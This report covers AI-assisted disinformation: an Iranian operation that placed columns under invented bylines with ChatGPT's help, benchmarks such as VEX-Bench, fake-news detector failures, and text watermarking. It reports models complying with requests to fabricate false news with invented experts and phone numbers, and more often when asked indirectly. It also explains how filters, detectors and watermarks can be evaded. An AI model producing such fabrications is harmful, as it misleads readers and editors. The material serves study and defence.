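The fakes might also do harm even when nobody believes them. Novaknown argues that viewers learn from exposed fakes not to trust a familiar logo. This is plausible, because Tulin and colleagues found that a video about AI disinformation led people to reject genuine news items as well as fake ones. But their video gave a general warning, and a fact-check of one clip may not make people as suspicious of other news.

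## Invented columnists and reporters whose copy was edited or written by AI

Propagandists can get articles published by real news outlets by inventing a writer and pitching to editors. Readers can expose a fake Euronews video by looking for the story on Euronews's site, but that check fails when the outlet has published the article. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes an Iranian operation, which OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines", that got articles published this way, and a Russian one that ran a fake think tank.

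### Seven writers who did not exist

The operation invented seven authors, including Ervin B. Hoskins, Michael Harrison, Noah Lamington and Ericka Feusier. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that their biographies mostly described American freelancers interested in conflict and human rights, though Lamington supposedly lived in New Zealand. Several had social media profiles, so an editor who searched for one of them could find a biography, earlier articles and matching accounts, all from the same operators. Each accepted article also made the next pitch look more credible.

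Most of the articles were commentary on the war between Iran, Israel and the United States, not reports of invented events. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* found a piece by "Lamington" in International Policy Digest about a revolt in the Israeli parliament, and work by "Feusier" on Eurasia Review and Common Dreams. Mina points out that an article can make a legitimate criticism of American policy while hiding who commissioned it, though the newspaper's headline calls the articles "hoaxes".

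The false identity still matters in an opinion column, because nobody was answerable for what these columns said. Seven writers who seem to have independently reached similar views also make an opinion look more widely shared than one client's campaign would.

That client is unknown. OpenAI traced the accounts to Iran and thought they probably belonged to a commercial firm running influence campaigns for hire, but could not identify it, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The articles suited the Iranian government, but the evidence doesn't establish that it ordered them.

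### What the operators asked ChatGPT to do

The operators gave ChatGPT a draft in English and asked it to check the draft against an outlet's submission guidelines. The model suggested changes, the operators approved them, and the model wrote a covering email to the editor. The operators also had it write Harrison's professional biography. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that they used it for internal reports and batches of social media comments.

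Honest users send nearly all of these requests too.

| Request | Who else might send it |
|---|---|
| Check a draft against an outlet's guidelines | A first-time contributor |
| Improve the English of a long article | An academic whose first language is Persian |
| Write a pitch to an editor | Any freelance journalist |
| Write a biography of Michael Harrison | A man called Michael Harrison |
| Report on a campaign's results | A public relations agency |
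| Write batches of political comments in two languages | Few people, though a researcher might want examples |

A filter that examines one request at a time has almost nothing to detect in the first four. The drafts don't have to contain false statements, and the model can't tell from them whether Hoskins exists. Asking the user wouldn't help, because the operators could say that he does. A model that refused to edit commentary on the war would turn away many real writers, particularly those who most need help with English. Whether a model should refuse requests that look harmless is a matter of policy, but refusing these would have required facts from outside the conversation.

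In another Iranian case, the request itself contained more evidence of misuse. Mina describes a September 2026 investigation by Anthropic into an operator who gave its model Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his writing. The operator used the results in conversations with people who, according to Anthropic, did not know they were dealing with an impersonator. A large collection of one real person's posts is at least a reason to look more closely at a request, although the activist himself might want a model to write in his style.

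### How much the AI added

Iranian operations had used OpenAI's models for articles before. OpenAI's *IUVM* (2024) describes accounts linked to the International Union of Virtual Media, an Iranian organisation, that generated and proofread English and French articles for websites. Two years later, the Bogus Bylines operators were getting their work accepted by editors at outlets they did not run.

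Darren Linvill of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub told NPR that AI gave the operators English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, rather than just saving them time. He thinks an Iranian operation would have found that much harder a few years ago. OpenAI, however, emphasized that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and said they used AI to make some of the work easier.

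OpenAI compared the seven authors to "Alice Donovan", an invented journalist whom a Russian campaign used in the 2010s. Her case shows that the method is older than AI-written copy. CounterPunch, an American magazine that had published her, found in 2017 that she had plagiarised much of her work. AI makes such copying harder to detect, because an editor can find a copied sentence with a search engine but can't find the source of a newly rewritten one that way. DCWeekly gained the same advantage when it stopped copying articles and began rewording them.

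Operators without AI can also hire people. The Russian operation in OpenAI's report recruited researchers in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for and who produced much of the fake think tank's material themselves. But employees cost money and may ask questions, and a chatbot subscription avoids both problems.

### What the accounts revealed

The accounts' activity as a whole looked much less ordinary than any single request. The users wrote their instructions mostly in Persian and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. They prepared articles for several supposedly unconnected Westerners, wrote political comments in bulk and drafted progress reports.

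None of these signs would be enough alone. Many Iranians use VPNs to get around censorship, and a public relations agency may write under several clients' names. Together, the signs fit a covert campaign much better than a freelance writer. The internal reports are particularly revealing, because a real columnist would have no reason to tell a superior how well an invented columnist was doing. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly for such reports, and Linvill told NPR that this attempt to save work helped get them caught.

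The reports can show what the operators were trying to do, but they are less reliable as evidence of success. OpenAI found that both operations used dubious or deceitful methods to exaggerate their results, and that the Russian operators took credit for events they had not caused. An investigator has to look for the articles separately.

Names from other companies can help with that search, because an AI company can look for them in its own records. The name Michael Harrison had already come up in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). Meta removed Hoskins's Instagram account in August.

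This kind of detection is slow. The articles OpenAI identified span about 15 months, from July 2025 to October 2026. Monitoring also requires the company to examine what users write, and it works only on its own service. Operators who run an open-weight model on a private server, as Dougan's network does, could edit the same columns without leaving any record at OpenAI.

### Almost 100 articles and an unknown number of readers

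OpenAI identified nearly 100 Bogus Bylines articles in about a dozen outlets, most of them small or medium-sized publications on international affairs. The figure includes republished articles, so the number of different texts was probably lower. DCWeekly published about as many articles in an average day in 2023, but Bogus Bylines placed its articles in outlets that already had readers.

The Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 of the articles under four of the names, according to an NBC News count that NPR cites. One outlet that OpenAI did not name had nearly two million followers on Facebook, about 355,000 on X and more than 544,000 on Instagram. Some publications promoted the articles through their own accounts. Follower counts give only a rough upper limit on readership, because most followers never see a given post and fewer still open the link.

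OpenAI rated the operation four on a six-point scale for influence operations because it had placed content in established media. The rating measures how far the material spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind. By contrast, the operation's social media comments drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI also found that campaigns aimed at established outlets generally seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

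### How the columns got past editors

One Hoskins column appeared in the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida. Mina recounts The Washington Post's findings on how it got there. The publisher, David Adlerstein, received it from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied his paper with commentary for years. He found the column thoughtful and suited to his readers, and he did not check who Hoskins was because he trusted PeaceVoice. PeaceVoice said it had not known about the deception either. Each could reasonably have assumed that the other had checked, or that an established author needed no checking.

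PeaceVoice then tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. This may discourage some people, but it addresses the wrong part of the problem. The column would have been just as deceptive if Hoskins's operators had written flawless English themselves, and a real columnist who uses a chatbot to correct grammar doesn't deceive readers about who is speaking. A rule requiring someone to speak to every new contributor would have been more relevant.

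Daily Kos, a progressive American site, published Hoskins in its community section. Anyone can post there without prior review, so the site's rule against "Pretending to be someone you're not" depends on users' honesty. The posts were still online when NPR reported on them. The Middle East Monitor took down the authors' pages and did not answer NPR's request for comment. Removing a page stops it from misleading new readers, but replacing it with a correction would also tell earlier readers that the author was invented.

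Hoskins claimed to be an American freelancer, but transparency information on his social media accounts indicated that the activity came from Iran. An editor could have seen the contradiction without special software. A careful operator can disguise this location with a VPN too, so a plausible location proves little, but a mismatch is a good reason to telephone the writer.

### Invented reporters who wanted a fee

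In August 2025 Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, reported that at least six publications had removed articles by "Margaux Blanchard", a supposed freelancer whose work appeared to be AI-generated. The publications included Wired, the American technology magazine, and Business Insider, which had published two personal essays under that name.

Unlike most of the Iranian columns, Blanchard's articles depended on invented facts. Her Wired feature about couples who married inside video games such as Minecraft quoted a Chicago wedding officiant whom Press Gazette could not find. The officiant was named, like the town clerk in the bronze goose story, so an editor could have looked for her, but nobody at Wired did before publication.

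In *How WIRED Got Rolled by an AI Freelancer* (2025), Wired explained that the story had not gone through a proper fact-check or a final edit by a senior editor, although stories by first-time contributors should generally get both. Suspicion began when the writer could not supply the details for Wired's payment system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor then ran the article through two AI detection tools, and both rated it as probably written by a human. The magazine's research staff looked into it further, and Wired retracted it.

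Jacob Furedi, the editor of a new magazine called Dispatch, caught Blanchard before publishing any of her work. She had pitched him a story about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where investigators supposedly trained in secret for death investigations. He found no trace of the town, and her answers to his questions made him more suspicious. He took the case to Press Gazette. His check took a few minutes and did not require knowing whether AI had written the pitch.

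In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that Business Insider had removed about 40 essays with suspect bylines. First-person essays are especially hard to check because the author is often the only source for claims such as whether they enjoy working from home.

In *Investigating a Possible Scammer in Journalism's AI Era* (2025), Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at the Toronto magazine The Local, described having the same doubts about a writer he could reach by telephone. "Victoria Goldiee" had sent him a promising pitch on private health care. Her work in well-known publications served as her reference, as published work had for the seven invented Iranian writers. Hune-Brown contacted people she had quoted in earlier articles, and several said they had never spoken to her. When he questioned her about this by telephone, she ended the call. The Guardian and the design magazine Dwell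 were among the publications that removed her articles.

### Which checks suit which fraud

Fact-checking is the best defence against someone like Blanchard, because a person who sells reporting without doing any has to invent people and places. It is much weaker against a columnist like Hoskins, who can build an argument from accurate facts reported by others. Payment details can help identify a fraudster who wants a fee, since he eventually has to provide somewhere to send it. They don't help when the outlet pays nothing for opinion columns, as is the case at many small outlets, or when a propagandist already paid by a client gives the work away.

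For commentary, an editor therefore has to check the contributor's identity. A video call is a reasonable start, though the operators could hire an actor or alter their faces with AI. A former employer or colleague is harder to fake if the editor finds their contact details independently. The operators could have invented any reference the contributor supplies.

A weekly paper with a tiny staff may not have time for these checks, which also make it harder for unknown writers to get published. Some writers, such as a dissident with family in Iran, have good reasons to use a pseudonym. An outlet can protect them by confirming their identities privately and telling readers that the names are not real.

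## VEX-Bench and detector tests: how models and software handle false stories in news form

Researchers have tested how well models and detectors handle false news stories when they have little information to go on. A model asked for a news story often has only the request, and much of the software that screens news for falsehoods examines only the text. An editor who doubts a writer, by contrast, can call the people quoted in the article.

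### What VEX-Bench measures

Fact-checkers can't examine every doubtful story, so they pick those that look important and checkable. A false story wastes more of their time if it looks worth checking but proves hard to check. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, designed to measure how much work AI-written falsehoods create for fact-checkers.

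The researchers drew 60 short topics, such as "Measles resurgence", from real news and removed the names of people, institutions and countries. The topics covered health, politics, public safety, finance, identity groups and the environment. For each topic, the researchers asked seven models to write a plausible but false or misleading article (the fabrication task) and to turn a true article into a misleading one (the rewriting task). They made each request in seven ways, one of which was a direct request, for a total of 5,880 attempts (7 models × 7 ways of asking × 60 topics × 2 tasks). They describe these as 5,880 articles, but the total includes refusals.

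GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, graded the finished articles from 1 to 5 on five dimensions:

- checkability, or how many specific claims the text makes that evidence could disprove
- the harm that could follow if people believed the text
- source credibility, or how much authority the text appears to have because it names institutions, reports and experts
- imposter legitimacy, or how closely the text resembles legitimate journalism
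- verification cost, from under a minute of checking to claims that only experts could settle

The VEX score combines these grades with how often the models produced an article at all:

VEX = SR × NR × (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + D₅) ÷ 5

SR, the success rate, is the share of attempts that returned a headline, body text and other required fields in a format that software could read. NR, the non-refusal rate, is the share of attempts that the model did not refuse. D₁ to D₅ are the average grades, rescaled so that 1 becomes 0% and 5 becomes 100%.

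For direct fabrication requests, SR was 42.1% and NR was 31.9%. The five grades were 77.6%, 52.8%, 51.5%, 51.1% and 54.9%, which average 57.6%. The score is therefore 0.421 × 0.319 × 0.576, or 7.7%.

This formula probably counts many refusals twice. A refusal in ordinary prose lowers NR, and it also lowers SR because it lacks the required fields. The model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 78.3% on both measures, presumably for the same 47 of the 60 topics, but multiplying the two gives only 61%. The 7.7% also comes from multiplying averages across all seven models, whereas averaging the models' individual scores would give about 15%. The separate figures are more informative than the combined score.

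### How often the models complied

The models complied with 31.9% of direct requests for fabrications and 15.0% of direct requests for misleading rewrites. They differed greatly from one another.

| Model | Complied with fabrication | Complied with misleading rewrite | Claims in its fabrications that a fact-checking agent could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 26.7% | 17.0% |
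| GPT-5.4 | 63.3% | 18.3% | 92.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.7% | 6.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7% | 20.0% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 3.3% | 5.0% | 100% (two articles) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 28.3% | – |

Compliance did not always produce a false story. GPT-5.4 answered most of the fabrication requests with an article, but the articles made few specific claims, and the fact-checking agent, a Claude model with web search, found support for 92.5% of them. An article like that can still mislead if its one false claim is the important one, but in many cases GPT-5.4 probably left out the false content requested. The non-refusal rate still counts these articles as compliance.

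Kimi K2.5 refused every request to fabricate a story but complied with more rewrite requests than any other model, while Grok did nearly the opposite. A model's record on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its record on the other. Each percentage is based on only 60 requests. Average compliance on both tasks rose when requests were less direct.

### Real institutions and invented people

How authoritative an article looked had little to do with whether its claims were true. Fabricated articles from two of the seven prompting methods scored nearly the same for source credibility (81.1% and 79.2%), but the agent could support 12.4% of the claims in one set and 53.1% in the other.

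The models often made their fabrications seem credible by naming real institutions. Depending on the model, between 52% and about 90% of the institutions named were real, compared with 5% to 36% of the people and 2% to 6% of the contact details. Invented telephone numbers often began with 202-555, which combines the area code for Washington, D.C. with a prefix that American films use for fictional numbers. The models also reused a small set of names for their invented experts, which Huang and colleagues think might help investigators identify which model wrote a text.

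Confirming that the Federal Reserve exists doesn't help a reader judge whether a story is true. Looking up the quoted expert or the press contact is a better test, but it doesn't always work. In one article by Grok about American interest rates, all nine people, institutions and contact details were real, but only one of the five claims checked was correct. The article said a Federal Reserve governor had dissented in a 9–1 vote, when the vote was unanimous, and put the number of new jobs at 151,000 instead of 275,000.

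Grok credited the Federal Reserve's press office and Bloomberg's news desk in the article's source line, although the request had not named any institution. A model can therefore impersonate a news outlet even when the user never mentioned one.

### The cost of writing and checking

Writing an article cost 1.45 US cents on average, and having the agent check it cost 17.86 cents, about 12 times as much. Web searches made up nearly two-thirds of the checking cost. The ratio of checking cost to writing cost was lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 3.6, and highest for Grok, whose articles cost 0.13 cents each to write and 21.6 cents to check.

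These figures compare one AI system with another. A human fact-checker would cost far more than 18 cents, but might not need to examine everything. The agent was told to extract 10 to 20 claims from each article, along with every name, whereas the editor of Dispatch exposed "Margaux Blanchard" by looking for one town. A newsroom can also publish a single check for all its readers. The cost of writing excludes the websites, videos and influencers that fabricators may need to get an article widely seen. The ratio shows that checking every AI-written article thoroughly would be expensive, but it doesn't show that fabricators have a twelvefold advantage overall.

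### Whether news form weakens refusal

GPT-5.2's grades describe how an article looks. To calibrate them, two of the researchers graded 100 articles by hand, using only the text. They used half to adjust GPT-5.2's instructions and the other half to test how well its grades agreed with the human ones. The agreement was good enough for this kind of research, and strongest for source credibility. But the researchers didn't ask ordinary readers whether they believed the articles, whereas the organisers of the Penn State competition did.

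The benchmark also did not compare news with other kinds of writing. The models could produce news reports, official statements, opinion pieces or social media posts, and Huang and colleagues do not report separate results for each. The grade for imposter legitimacy measured each text against the conventions of its own format, so a convincing press release could score as highly as a convincing news report.

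VEX-Bench therefore can't show that a style request by itself makes a model less likely to refuse. Testing that would require asking for the same falsehood with and without the style. Models complied more often with the benchmark's less direct requests, but those requests differed from the direct ones in more than style.

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, by telling them in eight languages to write articles stating claims that fact-checkers had found to be false. GPT-4o complied with 77% of the requests about Cameroon in English, 93% in French and 100% in Urdu. The claims and the news form were the same in each language, so refusal clearly depends on more than those two things. Every request was for an article, so this study can't show what difference the form made either.

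Refusals were much rarer in two studies of shorter texts. In *Do small language models generate realistic variable-quality fake news headlines?* (2025), 14 small models wrote 28,000 fake headlines. They refused about 2 in 10,000 requests for convincing headlines and 10 in 10,000 requests for poor ones. This difference is consistent with a professional style making models less likely to refuse, but it is based on very few refusals.

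*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) tested whether ten models would write posts supporting false claims in a simulated social network. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 of 540 claims, Claude Opus 5 refused three, and the other eight models refused none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every direct request in VEX-Bench, but the two tests used different models, claims and instructions, and any of these could explain the gap. The comparison therefore doesn't show that models write false posts more readily than false articles, which would be the reverse of what the claim about news style predicts.

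### Why detectors fail when the style changes

A fake-news detector estimates whether an article is false, whereas Grover's detector and software that looks for a watermark are meant to determine whether a machine wrote it. Developers usually train a fake-news detector on articles that people have labelled as real or fake. If most of the fake articles come from hoax sites and most of the real ones from established newspapers, the detector can do well by learning how the two groups write, without learning anything about the events they describe.

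Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, tested what happens when the style no longer matches. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite false stories in the style of CNN or the New York Times, and true stories in the style of the National Enquirer or the Sun, a British tabloid. They then ran 13 detectors on the results and compared their F1 scores, which combine two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

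Precision is the share of articles flagged as fake that are fake, and recall is the share of fake articles that the detector flags. A detector with 80% precision and 60% recall has an F1 score of about 69%. The researchers also calculated the F1 score with real articles as the target and averaged the two scores.

The largest fall was 38.33 percentage points, which later papers often quote as 38%. Llama 2's score fell from 71.0 to 32.6 on LUN, a collection of mostly political articles. The researchers asked Llama 2 to judge each article without training it as a detector. RoBERTa, a smaller language model that they trained for the task, fell from 82.1 to 52.5 on LUN but only from 74.1 to 71.0 on GossipCop, a collection of celebrity news. Wu and colleagues suggest that LUN's false articles encourage detectors to rely on style because they are satire, hoaxes and propaganda, which all have distinctive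 styles.

These scores reflect the combined effect of making false stories look reputable and true stories look like tabloid news. The four combinations of outlets give some idea of which disguise mattered more. RoBERTa's score on LUN changed by about one point when the false stories imitated the New York Times instead of CNN, and by 16 points when the true stories imitated the Sun instead of the National Enquirer.

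In one example, RoBERTa detected a false story about cannabis oil treating cancer but classified two restyled versions as real. But the scores suggest that much of the fall came from true stories in tabloid style. They give no sign that RoBERTa missed more false stories in CNN's house style than in the Times's, or the reverse, so the two styles may disguise false stories equally well.

In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) found a similar imbalance in three small open-weight models. Rewriting articles in a neutral or objective tone had little effect on how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. Sensational and emotional rewrites worsened that match much more, and cut accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original level. GPT-3.5 wrote all the rewrites, and its sensational style may be unusually uniform. The researchers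 also could not rule out that such odd text would make the models worse at any task.

On the hardest of Wu and colleagues' four test sets, all three models did worse than chance. Llama 3's accuracy on LUN fell from 86.9% to 37.1%, while the models' confidence stayed near 95%. A platform that sent only uncertain cases to human reviewers would miss most of these errors.

### True stories that software calls false

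A detector can also learn to treat AI writing as a sign of falsehood. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on real news by people, fake news by people and fake news by ChatGPT, so every AI-written article in the training data was fake. One version of RoBERTa then caught 99.9% of the fake celebrity news written by ChatGPT and 78.0% of that written by people. It accepted 80.9% of real articles written by people, but only 24.2% of real articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased.

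Such a detector would wrongly flag many honest writers who use a chatbot to improve their English. It would also look very accurate in a test where every AI-written article was fake.

Some newer models mistake real entertainment news for fake more often than real hard news. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, May 2026) tested four models on 1,421 real entertainment stories and 379 real hard-news stories, all from GossipCop, asking whether each was real or fake. GPT-5.2 called 20.9% of the entertainment stories and 12.1% of the hard-news stories fake. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 17.5% and 7.4%, respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors and showed no meaningful difference between the genres.

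To test whether style was responsible, Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the entertainment stories as hard news. DeepSeek wrongly called 10% of them fake both before and after the rewrite, correcting three mistakes and making three new ones. GPT-5.2's share rose from 22% to 32%. The rewrites were about 40% shorter than the originals, so they may have lost details that made the stories believable. With only 50 stories, the rise for GPT-5.2 could also be partly due to chance.

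The result fits Singh and colleagues' finding that rewriting stories in a sober tone changes little. In the models' explanations for a sample of their mistakes, Lai often found the objection that nobody could verify a claim about a celebrity's private life, or a general distrust of entertainment journalism, and a change of tone addresses neither.

### Proposed repairs

Wu and colleagues built a detector called SheepDog that is trained to rely less on tone. A language model rewrites each training article in a sober style and a sensational one, and training penalises SheepDog if it classifies either version differently from the original. SheepDog scored 85.6 on the restyled LUN articles, compared with 52.5 for ordinary RoBERTa, but its advantage on GossipCop was only about three points.

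GPT-3.5 wrote both the training versions and the test articles, which could have made the test too easy. But SheepDog scored 81.9 when Llama 2 replaced GPT-3.5, so the improvement doesn't depend entirely on using the same model for both. *Exposing Cross-Modal Consistency for Fake News Detection in Short-Form Videos* (2026) reports a benefit from a similar method, which trains a short-video detector on neutral, formal and sensational versions of the videos' captions.

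The bias against AI text has a similar remedy. When Su and colleagues added AI-paraphrased real news to the training data, RoBERTa's accuracy on such articles rose from 24.2% to 90.7%. The model also became better at detecting fake news written by people.

Changing a model's instructions takes fewer resources than retraining it but is less reliable. When Lai told DeepSeek to act as an expert fact-checker of entertainment news, it corrected 77 of 155 mistakes and still caught about half of the fake stories. Some of those corrections may be due to chance, because DeepSeek had changed its answer on 38% of an earlier set of mistakes when asked the same question again. With the same instruction, GPT-5.2 corrected only 3 of 33 mistakes and made seven new ones. Lai recommends that developers report how often a detector wrongly flags true stories in each genre, since a good overall score can hide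 frequent errors in one of them.

Filters that screen requests before a model answers also miss many requests for false news. Khan and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, on their requests for false articles. It flagged 42.6% of those in English and 9.1% of those in Igbo, a Nigerian language. Its predecessor flagged 6.1% in English, and the researchers attribute the improvement mainly to a new category for defamation. A false story about employment figures defames nobody, so it can easily fall outside all of the filter's categories.

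All these methods judge the wording of a request or an article. Khan and colleagues also tested a system that searches the web first and lets the model write only if the results support the claim. This reduced the number of false articles by up to 53% but also blocked many true ones. The system tended to treat a claim as false when it could not find clear support, and it found less evidence for some countries and languages than for others.

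## Watermarks in AI text and signatures on genuine articles

Software that classifies articles by their wording can make mistakes when the style changes. It is more reliable to add evidence of origin when the text is created. An AI company can watermark its model's output with a statistical pattern that software can detect but readers can't see. A publisher can sign its genuine articles so that software can confirm where they came from, though neither a watermark nor a signature shows whether a story is true.

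### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a scheme that is simple enough to check by hand. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and has a vocabulary of 50,000 or more to choose from. For each new token, the software takes four steps:

1. It puts the previous token through a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
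2. It uses this number to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. It adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's score for every green token.
4. It picks the next token using the adjusted scores.

The lists change with each token, so no word is always green. If δ is 2, the odds of a green token against a red one are multiplied by about 7.4. For example, if a model is equally likely to write "fence" or "enclose" and only "fence" is green, the chance of "fence" rises from 50% to 88%.

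The boost has little effect when one next word is far more likely than any other. After "Barack", a model will nearly always write "Obama". If "Obama" has a probability of 99.9% and is on the red list, its probability is still at least 99.3% after the boost. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that bans red tokens, which could prevent the model from writing the name.

A detector that has the rule for making the lists can reconstruct them from the text, without access to the model. It counts the green tokens and calculates:

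z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here g is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A writer who doesn't know the lists will use about γT green tokens by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of that number, so z is how many standard deviations g is above the number expected by chance.

If a quarter of the vocabulary is on the green list (γ = 0.25), an unmarked text of 200 tokens would contain about 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.12. A text with 90 green tokens would therefore have z = (90 − 50) / 6.12 ≈ 6.5. Fewer than one in a billion unmarked texts would score that high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at z = 4, which about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would exceed. A 200-token text would need at least 75 green tokens to exceed it.

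They tested the scheme on about 500 passages of 200 tokens each, which a small model wrote from news-like openings. With half the vocabulary on the green list, the detector caught 98.4% of them. In the passages it missed, the model had typically reproduced human writing from its training data almost word for word.

Repeated names can cause a detector to flag human writing as watermarked. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written profile that uses the full name 20 times gains 20 green tokens from one coincidence. The detector can avoid this by counting each distinct pair of tokens only once.

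### SynthID-Text and its tournament

The best-known watermark in commercial use is Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes the method. The watermark changes how the software picks a token from the model's scores, without changing the scores themselves.

Suppose the model has written "The council voted to" and needs the next word. For a three-round tournament, the software first draws eight candidates using the model's probabilities, so a likely word can appear several times. Here it draws "fence" four times, "enclose" twice, and "screen" and "protect" once each. A secret key and the previous four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each word in each round. The candidates then compete in random pairs, and the software breaks ties at random.

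| Round | Matches, with each word's score in that round | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fence 0, enclose 1; fence 0, fence 0; screen 1, fence 0; enclose 1, protect 0 | enclose, fence, screen, enclose |
| 2 | enclose 0, fence 1; screen 1, enclose 0 | fence, screen |
| 3 | fence 1, screen 0 | fence |

The model writes "fence", which scored 0, 1 and 1 in the three rounds, an average of 0.67. A detector with the same key recalculates these scores for every token and averages them:

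score = (sum of the scores of all tokens in all rounds) / (m × T)

where m is the number of rounds and T is again the number of tokens. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text averages more, because words with higher scores tend to win. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which gives the detector more evidence per token.

With two candidates in each match, a word such as "fence" wins under some keys and loses under others, but its probability averaged over all possible keys is the same as without a watermark. A company can strengthen the watermark by putting more candidates in each match, but this somewhat reduces the quality of the text.

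Google tested the watermark on live users of Gemini, its chatbot. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared the ratings on about 20 million responses. The watermarked model's share of thumbs-up ratings was 0.01% higher and its share of thumbs-down ratings was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

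This is strong evidence that ordinary users don't notice a loss of quality, although Google ran the test itself and published only the totals. The ratings covered all kinds of conversation and measured satisfaction, so they don't show how well the detector works on news. In a separate test on two open-weight models, *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) found that SynthID-Text affected prose no more than changing the random starting number did.

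### Where AI companies use text watermarks

Google DeepMind (2024) announced text watermarking for the Gemini app and website in May 2024. Anthropic followed in August 2026 to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks. The marking applies worldwide.

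OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it. Its concerns included false alarms at scale and the burden on non-native speakers, who rely more on AI help with their writing, according to Nemecek and colleagues. In October 2026, the company announced a watermark called textGrain for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, starting with users in the European Union, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Developers who use OpenAI's models in their own products can choose to turn the watermark on. OpenAI says textGrain "matched or exceeded" methods such as SynthID-Text, but its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* also describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

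Ordinary readers can't check for most of these marks. Anthropic offers its detector to selected organisations, including media companies and fact-checkers, and OpenAI is offering its own to researchers first. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) explains that AI companies keep tight control of their detectors and keys. They have good reason to protect the keys, because anyone with a key could put a company's watermark on text its model never wrote. A fabricator could do this to make a genuine article look machine-written.

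Each company also has its own key and may use its own method. Anthropic's detector can estimate whether Claude was involved in a text, but it can't recognise text from ChatGPT or Gemini. An editor who wants to check a submission for text from all three needs access to three detectors.

Outsiders have difficulty even confirming that a watermark exists. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) looked for Claude's watermark without the key by repeatedly asking a model to pick one of four words after a series of digits, then checking whether the digits shifted its choices consistently. Ten versions of the test found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says has one. A redesigned test found a clear pattern, but the model had refused many requests, so the planned analysis was inconclusive. An unmarked open-weight model also showed a shift of the same size.

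Better evidence came in November. By then Anthropic had listed another model, Claude Sonnet 5, as watermarked, and the model's answers to the same prompts showed a pattern like Fable's that had been absent in September. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation. Given the ten failed attempts, it would be a mistake to conclude that a model has no watermark because a public test can't find one.

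Outsiders also can't confirm what information the marks carry. Anthropic says that its watermark can't identify a user or an organisation. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could identify customers by giving each one a different key, and that no outside test could reveal this. A journalist who uses a chatbot to translate a confidential document has to trust what the company says about its watermark.

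### Why wire copy carries a weaker mark

A watermark works only where the model can choose between acceptable words, and news reports often leave little choice. Anthropic gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Agency reports contain many such passages. Once the user has given the place, date and agency, a model can write the dateline in only one way. Names, official titles and figures are also fixed, and in phrases such as "did not respond to a request for comment", each word strongly suggests the next. A stylebook narrows the choice further by prescribing one spelling or abbreviation where ordinary prose allows several.

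A model has to reproduce a genuine quotation exactly, so the quotation can't carry a watermark. When the model invents a quotation, such as a comment from the town clerk of Pindle Marsh, it can choose among many plausible sentences, which leaves room for a watermark. A story that a model has largely invented may therefore carry a stronger watermark than an accurate report based on a reporter's notes. But if a propagandist supplies the invented quotation, its wording is as fixed as that of a real one.

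Watermarks are also harder to detect in short texts. In the green-list example, 45% of the 200 tokens were green and z was 6.5. With the same share of green tokens, a 50-token news brief has a z of only about 3.3, which is below the threshold, and a headline would have an even lower z. The European marking rules make an exception for "very short text", according to Information Age.

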